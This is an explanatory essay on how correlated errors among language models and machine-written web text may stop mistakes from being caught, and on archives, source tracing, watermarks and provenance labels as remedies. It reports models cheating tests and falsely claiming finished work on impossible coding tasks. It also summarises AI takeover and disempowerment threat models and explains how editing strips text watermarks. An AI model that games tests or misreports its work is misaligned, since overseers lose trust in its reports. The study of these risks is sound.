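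Other researchers have measured error correlation in different tasks. Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten models acting as judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities.

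| Study | Task | Number of sources | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Fermi estimates | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

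The correlations vary too much to reduce the weight of all machine-written sources by the same amount. Part of the variation comes from the tasks, since an error in a numerical estimate differs in kind from a wrong choice between options. But the group counted as at most four independent sources in each of these studies.

People share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In Kohli's study, ten people's answers counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions, while nine models' answers counted as 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison probably overstates how independent the people were. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have been counted.

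Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's nine models were each wrong about 32% of the time on the main set of questions, but when all nine agreed, they were wrong only 9.1% of the time. Unanimous agreement was therefore fairly good evidence on these questions, but not proof. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

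A majority vote can be less accurate than one good source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including many where the majority was wrong.

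### Errors that every model shares

The effective number can also be misleading because it uses only the correlation between pairs. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model gets two wrong, and each pair has exactly one wrong question in common. Here are two ways this could happen:

| Question | First case: models that are wrong | Second case: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
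| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, any two models' errors are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective sources. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. In the first case, someone who asked all three models question 1 would get only wrong answers.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for questions that 67 models from 21 providers all got wrong. The models all failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model using the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate. Chen also didn't count how often the models gave the same wrong answer, which matters because a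 reader who sees different answers can at least tell that something is wrong.

### What this means for pages written by different models

Suppose ten websites each used a different model to write about the museum. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's study, the ten pages would count as about 2.2 independent sources. Pages from different models are more independent than pages from the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. At those correlations, ten pages from one model would count as 1.1 independent sources and ten pages from different models as 1.6.

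Choosing chatbots from different companies adds less variety than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

These figures describe models working from their training. If ten models search the web and find the same page, their articles can all repeat the date it gives, even if the models would have made different mistakes on their own. The twenty rewritten pages in the Naver experiment shared an origin in this way.

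### Where errors scatter

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models would agree on a wrong answer elsewhere, because each question offers only a few wrong answers. A chatbot that doesn't know a museum's founding date can pick from dozens of years, and it has even more options when it invents the title of a paper. When chatbots give different wrong answers, a reader who compares them can tell that something is wrong.

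Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and looked up the titles in three large databases. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. When Naser asked the same model three times, 28.6% of the references it gave only once matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

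The real contrast is probably smaller, because Naser's matching was strict. It rejected many references that nearly matched a real work, and 71 of the 75 near matches checked were genuine. Agreement between models also favours famous papers. The real works the models named typically had several hundred citations or more, so a reader who trusted only titles that several models gave would reject some genuine but obscure ones.

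*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but accurate ones for real references. Asking a model several times who wrote a paper can therefore expose a fake even when the model gives the same title each time.

Agreement is less reliable when there are few possible answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which members of a graduate course asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement was a better guide, though still far from dependable, in a mathematics competition where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1 is now an old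 model, so the 48% may not apply to current ones.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results from comparing different models. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and the researchers tried several ways of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement with other models worked best on every set of problems where there was still room for improvement. It worked because the models' mistakes were different enough to cancel out, but it could not correct mistakes they shared.

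Models can give the same wrong answer without copying each other if their training text leads them to it. In an example from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears alongside computer scientists much more often on the web. Another model trained on similar text could easily make the same association.

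Guesses about the museum's date could converge in a similar way. If the town celebrated its founding in 1897 and many web pages describe the celebration, several chatbots may give that year for the museum too. Their agreement would look like confirmation, even if none of them had access to another's answer.

Chatbots' guesses also may not scatter if one of them has been published where later chatbots can find it. Naser's models did not have to search the web. A model that does search can find a ghost reference in an index, and several models could return the same invented title this way.

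## Whether polluted references stop AI errors from being caught

Shared mistakes do limited harm if somebody eventually notices and corrects them. One can reasonably argue that somebody will, at least when the mistakes come from AI systems without lasting goals, because such systems have no motive to hide mistakes or resist repair.

### Why a system without goals should be easy to correct

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) provides much of the basis for this argument. The book-length report treats advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with its own aims. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler gives translation as an example. A translation system finishes the page and stops, and it gains nothing by concealing a mistranslation.

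Drexler also argues that separate services make adversarial checks possible, that collusion between AI systems is fragile, and that AI can help people criticise and monitor AI. He claims only that this reduces the problem of control, and he warns that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he concludes that the report's general picture still fits, although language models turned out very differently from anything he had expected.

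In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, a critic of gloomier forecasts asks why, if the AI systems in use turn out to serve people badly, people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace those systems with better ones.

Current models are less open about their mistakes than the translation example suggests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of models misreporting their own work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. A model can learn to do this without a hidden long-term plan if training rewards work that looks finished. These false claims were easy to count because the testers already knew the tasks were impossible.

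### The challenge in five steps

Even if no system hides anything, the people who are supposed to correct it still have to notice the mistake. Machine-written reference material could prevent that as follows:

1. To find an error, people need something independent to compare the claim with.
2. For many claims, they compare it with published text.
3. AI systems write a growing share of published text.
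4. Different AI systems tend to make the same errors.
5. Errors can therefore last, even though no person or system intends them to.

The conclusion is only that errors *can* last, which would be true even if few did. How much this matters depends on how well the earlier steps of the argument hold, and for which claims.

### What people can compare a claim with

People can find some errors without a second source. If a page dates a museum's opening to 1897 and its founder's birth to 1899, the reader knows that something is wrong. Asking a chatbot the same question twice may also reveal an error by producing two different dates. But these checks will miss a wrong date if the page is internally consistent and the chatbot gives the same date every time. The reader then needs evidence from another source, and even one that is only partly independent can help, as Goldman's argument about experts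 showed.

That evidence doesn't have to be text, which is a serious objection to the whole challenge. Web pages can't change the result of an experiment. If a formula underestimates how far a beam bends, the beam will still bend further than predicted, however many pages repeat the formula. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century despite a lack of supporting evidence, but gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

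The same paper points out that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with much confidence. The objection is therefore stronger where reality contradicts a mistake sooner. The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Kind of claim | What contradicts a mistake | How soon | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
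| Running code | The program crashes or fails a test | Seconds to days | The fault appears only with inputs that nobody has tried |
| Bridge loads | A separate calculation, a load test or measured bending | Weeks to years | A safety margin hides the error until an unusually heavy load |
| Drug side effects | Clinical trials and reports from patients | Months to years | The effect is rare, or resembles an illness that patients get anyway |
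| Local history | An original record | Whenever somebody looks | Nobody has a practical reason to look |
| Long-term policy | Results compared with what would have happened otherwise | Years to decades | Many things change at once, and there is no comparison group |

Errors in code can be caught quickly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, note that language models sometimes repeatedly invent the same software package, a bundle of ready-made code that a program can load. If a programmer runs a chatbot's program that relies on one of these packages, an error message naming the missing package appears within seconds, even if three chatbots and a thousand web pages recommend it.

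But if somebody has since published a package under the invented name, perhaps a malicious one, the program will load it without a warning. Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed, since a program that mishandles 29 February may run correctly for almost four years.

People would be slow to catch the error in the museum's founding date. Suppose the town accepts 1897 and celebrates the museum's 150th anniversary in 2047, 14 years early. The celebration wouldn't expose the error. To find it, somebody would have to open the minute book, the only source that contradicts the date. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody does so and corrects the date everywhere, the error has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If people are less curious because several web pages agree, and the yearly chance falls to 0.5%, it has an even chance of lasting 138 years.

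Drug side effects fall between these cases. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. Once 30,000 patients have taken the drug, the chance of at least one case is 95%. But a doctor still has to connect the reaction with the drug, and a doctor who looks up earlier reports is relying on published text again.

Long-term policy is difficult for a different reason. Many people care whether a policy works, but its results are ambiguous. Suppose a city starts a training scheme for unemployed people because a chatbot's summary exaggerated the benefits of earlier schemes. If unemployment falls over the next ten years, the scheme may have helped, or the economy may have improved. If unemployment rises, supporters can say it would have risen further without the scheme. Unless the city set up a comparison group at the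 start, it won't learn from its own experience that the summary was wrong.

Simulations also suggest that the harm from copying depends on whether people notice when a copied answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, an older result about learning. Copying other people is easier than finding things out, but copiers add no new information. As more people copy, what they copy becomes less reliable, until the population is no better off on average than if nobody had copied. Collins and colleagues found that the paradox still held when people could also learn from an AI system that followed the population's average. It disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed then learned for themselves. A programmer can do that because the program crashes, but a reader who copies the museum's date never finds out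 that the copy failed.

### How much of the text has changed

Machine-written text is a growing share of the web, but it is least common on government, university and heavily linked sites. Someone who checks a tax deadline on an official website is unlikely to be misled by a chatbot's mistake, and the same is largely true for other claims that have an official page. Claims about small museums, minor historical figures or local businesses are harder to check reliably because they may appear only on less prominent sites, where machine-written text is more common.

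Nobody has yet shown that AI has made the web less accurate, either. The one direct test found no significant rise in false statements, but the test was small.

Even a much larger test of accuracy would not show whether people can still catch errors, because a page can be accurate overall and still be useless for checking other pages. Suppose 100 websites take the same 100 facts from one chatbot, which gets 97 of them right. Every site is 97% accurate, which may be better than before, but all 100 sites give the same wrong answer for each of the three facts the chatbot got wrong. If the sites had been 95% accurate and had made their mistakes independently, a reader could have found nearly all of the errors by comparing a few sites.

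Older records are a better answer to the challenge. The minute book's contents cannot have come from a chatbot, and for events before late 2022 there is an enormous amount of other text that today's chatbots had no part in writing. If a chatbot introduces an error about those events, it can be corrected as long as the relevant record survives.

Older text is less useful for catching AI errors about recent events, because it doesn't cover things like a museum that opened in 2025. People still record such events without a chatbot, in building permits, photographs and signed minutes, but these records help only if somebody keeps them and readers can find them. Each year, events that older text doesn't cover will also make up a larger share of what people look up.

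Measurements of machine-written text probably understate how much published text depends on AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films ever made and then writes an article about them without further help. An AI-text detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, although the model chose the films. A local reporter who asks a chatbot for the museum's date and types it into a story does the same thing. Nobody knows how common this is, and no study of wording could measure it.

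### Whether the errors match and last

The tests in the previous section support the claim that AI systems share errors, though less strongly for questions with many possible answers, such as those asking for a founding date.

Bowkis and colleagues give another reason the remaining errors may be hard to see. Developers train models partly on human approval, so training tends to remove the mistakes that human reviewers notice. Suppose a model starts with 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and training removes 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The model now makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but 80 of the remaining 90 are subtle. A reviewer who has learned to look for obvious mistakes will find little wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect in AI safety research but do not measure it. The same selection could affect chatbot answers in general.

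They also expect some mistakes to be unlike human ones. For example, a research agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test whether another model is scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

Errors can last without anyone intending it, as the Brazilian aardvark and "vegetative electron microscopy" did. Wachter and colleagues describe a larger case, the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of its articles by replacing English words with Scots ones from a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people read the articles, so few could object. The teenager was an enthusiast and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

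When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote something like English in a Scottish accent. They present this as an error that ChatGPT learned from a reference source. The explanation is plausible, but the test was a single exchange, and ChatGPT could have learned to write this way from the many jokes and novels that imitate Scottish speech.

They call this kind of output "careless speech", which they define as an answer to a factual question that appears authoritative but has at least one of these faults: it contains a false statement, gives only one side of a debate, leaves out vital context, expresses no uncertainty, lacks references, or misrepresents the sources it cites. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small inaccuracies stated confidently, which can convince experts as well as beginners.

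Wachter and colleagues distinguish the immediate harm to a person who believes a false statement from a slower, shared harm. As careless speech accumulates, they argue, it erodes common knowledge and weakens the procedures by which people test claims. Their argument explains well how many small errors could matter more together than separately. It does not show how large the shared harm is, and they say a full accounting is not yet possible. They also base part of their prediction on how models deteriorate when trained on their own output. In later experiments, keeping the original data prevented most of that deterioration, so the comparison is less alarming now than it was in 2024.

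### Errors that people copied before AI

People have always copied errors, which could make AI seem less important. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) mentions the twelfth-century Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te, who complained that the spread of books had led scholars to stop memorising and comparing texts, and that errors were being repeated as a result. Scholarship continued nonetheless, as it did through centuries of misprinted references and false newspaper stories.

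This history is good evidence that copying alone does not stop people from correcting errors, but weaker evidence that they can cope with any amount of copying. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that writers who all relied on Google's top results produced the same kind of repetition, but points out that AI makes it much cheaper. If there are ten times as many pages and the same number of people checking them, each page gets a tenth as much attention on average.

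But AI also makes some kinds of checking easier. Nobody could have audited 111 million scientific references by hand, for example. A model can compare every sentence in an article with the source it cites, if the source is online. When claims can be checked this way, software could find errors faster than people and chatbots add them.

Automated checking helps less when the deciding evidence isn't online. A program can quickly compare a thousand web pages about the museum, but it can't read the minute book in the archive. If automated checks replace visits to the archive instead of adding to them, the date will pass more checks than before without anyone looking at the record.

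### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

The museum example concerns a false statement that displaces a true one. Peterson describes a slightly different problem, which he calls knowledge collapse. The information available to people gradually narrows as they lose unusual knowledge, because common knowledge is so much easier to get. This differs from model collapse because people, unlike models, can choose to look elsewhere.

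In Peterson's simulation, a curve represents everything there is to know about some subject. Common ideas are in the middle and rare ones are in the two tails. The curve is a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with somewhat more in its tails. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Each person decides whether to learn from the whole curve at full price or from an AI system at a discount. The AI system mostly offers ideas from the middle.
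2. People decide according to what they expect to gain personally.
3. Whatever they learn also becomes public, so others benefit from it without paying.
4. The 100 most recent pieces of knowledge, smoothed into a curve, make up what the public knows.

People therefore seek out too little rare knowledge, because each person pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Peterson measures the gap between the public's curve and the true one with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 without a discount, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount.

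Peterson's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. He gives a ratio of 3.2 for a 50% discount, but his own distances imply about 4.4. For scale, a public that had completely lost one part of the curve and kept the rest in the right proportions would be at a distance of 0.22 if it had lost about 9% of all knowledge, and 0.40 if it had lost about 29%.

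These numbers follow from the settings Peterson chose, so they are not an estimate of what AI has done or will do. The model shows that an extra source of information can do harm. Easier access to some knowledge can leave everyone knowing less overall, even if nobody says anything false and everybody behaves sensibly.

Peterson's model assumes that only the latest 100 pieces of knowledge influence the public, as though libraries threw away their older books. This assumption matters a great deal for reference sources, because in reality the minute book stays on its shelf and somebody can bring it back into use after decades of neglect. Some records are lost rather than just ignored. Peterson mentions the Roman recipe for concrete, which people lost, and researchers still can't fully explain why the concrete is so durable.

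In the simulations, the harm also shrinks if people realise how valuable rare knowledge could be, because more of them then pay the full price for it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the concern that people may not get the chance to notice what they are missing, since a few widely used models could influence which subjects they think about at all.

A later model describes a related risk, that people will put less effort into learning when AI can do the work, and so stop adding to the knowledge that both people and AI rely on. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses that model and considers the risk real but the collapse "not guaranteed". The model's result depends on how much effort people withdraw, which its creators did not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend. Researchers attributed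 a 25% fall in Stack Overflow posts to ChatGPT, which is one measurement of withdrawn effort, but it covers a single site over six months.

### Three outcomes of very different size

Librarians and Wikipedia's volunteers still find errors, but they now spend more hours doing it.

Local errors, such as a false date, a nonexistent paper or an invented detail in a small Wikipedia article, can also survive for years because nobody has a reason to check them. Individual cases are well documented, but nobody knows how many such errors there are or whether AI has made them more common overall. Even a local error can do serious harm, for instance if a doctor relies on a systematic review that cites invented studies.

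A society-wide loss of correction would be much worse, because people could no longer discover or reverse serious mistakes in the systems that govern their lives. Of the three outcomes, only this one bears directly on catastrophe. There is no evidence that it has happened, and the other two would not automatically lead to it. For example, engineers could still test a bridge even if reference sources contained a million wrong founding dates.

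In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes one way AI errors could go uncaught. He begins with the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. Trial and error works well for the first kind, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. A police force can find out within weeks whether a new method reduces reported crime, but finding out whether it prevents crime is much harder. Christiano also points out that it is easier to reduce a person's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge. This applies directly to reference sources, because a search that returns five copies of the same page makes a person feel more certain without telling them more than one copy would.

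*What failure looks like* predicts that people will at first notice when a measure has become misleading, and improve it. But as AI systems take over more of the economy and government, repairing the measures will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will hand that job to AI systems too. Those systems will again pursue whatever is easiest to measure. For example, reported crime will fall because the police suppress complaints. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

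Polluted references could remove the evidence that a measure has failed. Suppose police figures show a 30% fall in reported crime while a household survey shows no change in the number of victims. The city can see from the discrepancy that something is wrong with the police figures. If it stops paying for the survey and relies on AI-written assessments of public safety that all draw on those figures, it will have more documents, but they won't reveal the discrepancy.

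Christiano's account does not show that AI systems without goals would lead to catastrophe, though, because the systems he describes do pursue goals. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, he explains that they optimise for measurable objectives and that he never meant to distinguish between agents and other systems. He says he is talking about agents if "agentic" includes everything that steers the future, and he agrees that other reasoning isn't concerning. His account therefore doesn't cover a web page with the wrong date, which does not steer anything.

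The critic in that discussion also doubts that misleading measures would win out so easily. A company whose employees hold beliefs that merely score well on simple tests should lose to one whose employees think usefully, because customers and costs don't depend on the tests. The critic worries more about organisations that succeed by pleasing politicians who look only at simple measures, which matches the contrast between code and long-term policy. Christiano replies that growth and making money are also easy to measure, so companies can pursue them well even if the wider results are bad.

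Another commenter on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, expects people to reverse the damage. He argues that if they have AI systems that mostly do what they want, they will immediately use them to build better ones and undo problems such as manipulation for clicks. If they have lost the power to do that, he expects them to lose nearly all control over the future. He thinks any situation between these two is unstable. Christiano himself thinks the most likely outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

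### What else a catastrophe would require

Uncorrected errors in reference sources would have to combine with several other conditions before they could contribute to a catastrophe.

The error would have to concern something with very high stakes, and events would have to reveal it too late. A wrong belief about whether an AI system is safe could meet both conditions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to infer its behaviour from substitutes, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models. If developers judge this evidence too favourably, they may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

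For an AI error to go uncaught, other safeguards would have to fail at the same time. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the success of defence in depth, the use of several protections in case some fail, depends on how far their failures are uncorrelated. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous faults independently, all three will miss one fault in 1,000. If half of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness they share, all three will miss about one in 20.

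People would also have to be unable to change course after discovering the error. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people build a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they will eventually be unable to roll back the changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen in small steps, as AI replaces human labour and thinking and weakens the means by which people control institutions, including voting and consumer choice. In the museum example, nothing prevents the town from changing the sign once it discovers that the date is wrong.

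Polluted sources could most plausibly contribute to harm through safety research. If AI agents run the experiments, write the analyses and summarise the literature, a safety assessment may cite hundreds of documents that share a few mistaken assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the assessment could then be badly wrong even if every individual result is correct, because reviewers would treat related evidence as independent. Their argument concerns a future research process, and nobody has observed such a failure. The final harm in their scenario also comes from deploying a system with dangerous goals. Research agents with no hidden aims of their own could still let such a system through by making errors that nobody corrects.

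## Methods for keeping or restoring an independent check

The simplest way to keep an independent check on chatbots is to preserve text written before they existed. To check newer facts, people need original records, labels that show where a text came from, or software that looks for errors. Each method catches only some kinds of failure, and the most reliable one is the slowest.

### Text captured before chatbots

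Dolezal and colleagues found practically no AI-generated text among websites first archived before ChatGPT's release. Older pages can contain other machine-made text, such as template articles and machine translations, but a page saved in 2019 cannot contain text copied from a chatbot's answer.

People often compare such pages to steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after 1945 traces of radioactive material in the air ended up in the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, including steel from German warships sunk at Scapa Flow in 1919. In Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*, Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge makes the same comparison, saying that data collected before 2022 has little, if any, contamination from generative AI.

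The comparison with steel made before nuclear testing is too optimistic in one respect. Radioactivity in the air has fallen since the 1963 treaty that restricted nuclear tests, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments, but machine-written text does not decay. Text written before chatbots can also be false. The false nickname "Brazilian aardvark" dates from 2008, so an archive from before ChatGPT contains it too.

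A page's owner can change the date shown on it, so the reader needs a date recorded by someone else. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine records when it saved each copy of a page, so a reader can look up earlier versions of the attractions page from the museum example. If a copy from 2019 already gives 1897 as the founding date, ChatGPT did not introduce the error, and the reader should look for an older source. If a copy from 2021 has no founding date and one from 2024 gives 1897, a chatbot could plausibly have introduced the error. This check takes a few minutes, provided the archive saved the page at the right times.

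People cannot use an archive from before late 2022 to check newer facts, such as whether a drug approved last year has a rare side effect. They need newly archived pages for that, and many publishers are now trying to prevent archiving.

Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, examined news sites' robots.txt files, which set out which pages automated programs may visit. In January 2026, 241 sites disallowed at least one program associated with the Internet Archive. By May, 382 did, including 342 local news sites. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive, although none had confirmed to the journalists that this had happened.

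The increase is partly a result of better counting. Between January and May, the journalists added more of the archive's programs to their list and checked some extra sites by hand. According to the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, the list also includes a program name that the Wayback Machine does not use. The 382 sites have therefore tried to limit archiving, but the archive may still be saving some of them. *The New York Times* has gone further. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, Graham described the newspaper's measures as a "hard block" that began in late 2025.

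Many large publishers also block Common Crawl, which supplies text to AI developers and to several of the studies of machine-written text described earlier. ECO's *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA* (2026) reports that the consultancy FT Strategies analyzed 70 large publishers and found that 68.6% blocked Common Crawl's program, more than blocked any other. Only 22.9% blocked the OpenAI program that lets ChatGPT cite them in search answers, and none completely blocked Google's search program. A chatbot may therefore be able to cite a news article that no public archive has saved. Future studies based on Common Crawl could also overstate the machine-written share of the web, because they would miss more of the professionally edited sites.

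Blocking new captures does not by itself delete old ones, so most of the damage will be to the record of recent events. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that publishers can fight AI companies in court without shutting out non-profit archives. Archives also have to defend themselves against heavy automated traffic. The Internet Archive apologises in *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) because its protections sometimes block real readers by mistake.

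### Following a claim back to its record

A reader who cannot find a trustworthy old page can look for the record that somebody made at the time. For the museum's date, this could work as follows:

1. The reader writes down exactly what the claim is. "Founded" might mean the council's vote, the purchase of the building or the day the first visitors came in.
2. The encyclopedia cites the attractions page for 1897, so the reader opens that page. It gives no source, and the trail ends there.
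3. The reader asks who would have had to write the event down when it happened. The council paid for the museum, so its minutes should mention it.
4. The county archive finds the minute book. The entry from 1911 records an opening that has taken place, and not a plan for one.
5. The reader looks for a second record by someone who did not rely on the clerk, such as a newspaper report by a journalist who attended.
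6. The reader publishes a photograph of the entry with its shelf number and asks the encyclopedia's editors to correct the date.

The last step saves the next person a trip and gives search engines a page to find that does not come from a chatbot.

Counting agreeing pages is much quicker, but one record can outweigh many pages. In the earlier calculation, ten pages that agreed on a date, with a 30% chance that all were copies, left a 4.4% chance that the date was false. Suppose those pages say 1897 and the minute book says 1911. Assume that the clerk wrote the right year 99% of the time, that the clerk's mistakes could fall on any of 50 years, and that, if 1897 is false, the true year is equally likely to be any of the 50. The entry is then about 100 times as likely if 1897 is false as if it is true:

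odds that 1897 is false = (0.044 / 0.956) × 100 ≈ 4.6 to 1

The chance that 1897 is false rises from 4.4% to about 82%. A 1911 newspaper report giving the same year as the minutes would raise that chance above 99%, as long as the journalist had not copied the minutes. Ten more pages giving 1897 would change it very little.

The same procedure works for measurements. A fact-checker should be able to trace a claim about a river's highest flood to a gauge reading, and then find out where the gauge stood and who last tested it.

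Tracing one date to its original record can take an afternoon, so it makes sense for a claim that a safety decision depends on, or one that hundreds of other pages will copy, but not for every sentence in an encyclopedia. Records also disappear, and clerks make mistakes. New records may be machine-written. If a council uses a chatbot to summarise a meeting and nobody corrects the summary, the official minutes can contain a hallucination, and the reader would have to check the recording to find it.

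### What a label can prove

Tracing would be easier if text came with a reliable record of its origin. The two main ways to provide one are watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the wording, and signed provenance records, which are statements about a file that software can verify.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known text watermark in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the halves and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the strength of the evidence is:

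z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a marked text has 140, its z-score is about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. Editing weakens the mark quickly, because each test needs two neighbouring tokens to survive. The table assumes that 70% of the tokens in the original text are green and that an editor replaces tokens at random.

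| Text | Expected green tokens | Chance of at least as many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 200 tokens, a fifth replaced | 126 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 200 tokens, half replaced | 110 | About 9% |
| 20 tokens, unedited | 14 | About 6% |

The mark therefore survives light editing of a long passage, but rarely a full paraphrase or a translation. It is also weak in text that allows little choice of words, such as a name or a quotation. If a reporter takes the wrong year, 1897, from a chatbot and types it into a story, the story will repeat the error without the mark.

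A strong watermark shows that a particular company's model probably produced much of the wording. A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because the text might come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or somebody might have edited the mark away. AI companies bear most of the cost and have to decide who gets the key for detecting the watermark. A public testing tool would help readers, but it would also let people keep editing a text until the tool no longer detected the watermark.

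The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software records facts about a file, such as who made it and with what tool, and adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The maker signs this record with a private digital key. A reader's software checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hash. If someone has changed even one letter of the file since it was signed, the two hashes will differ.

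If the county archive signed its scan of the minute book this way, a reader could confirm that the archive had issued it and that nobody had altered it since. The signature would not prove that the clerk wrote down the right year. Readers must also trust the signer about anything the software did not observe, since a writer can retype a chatbot's answer and sign it as human work.

Compatible editing software can add a signed entry linked to the earlier ones, so the history can survive editing. But copying and pasting text does not copy its record, and many websites remove such records from uploaded files. Signed records are therefore more useful for scans, photographs and finished documents than for ordinary web text.

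### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically feasible. Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated.

Both requirements have exceptions. Providers need not mark the output if the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user wrote. Publishers need not disclose AI use if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The second exception is sensible for readers who care about accuracy, because the text has been checked, but it relies on publishers to be truthful about whether the review took place.

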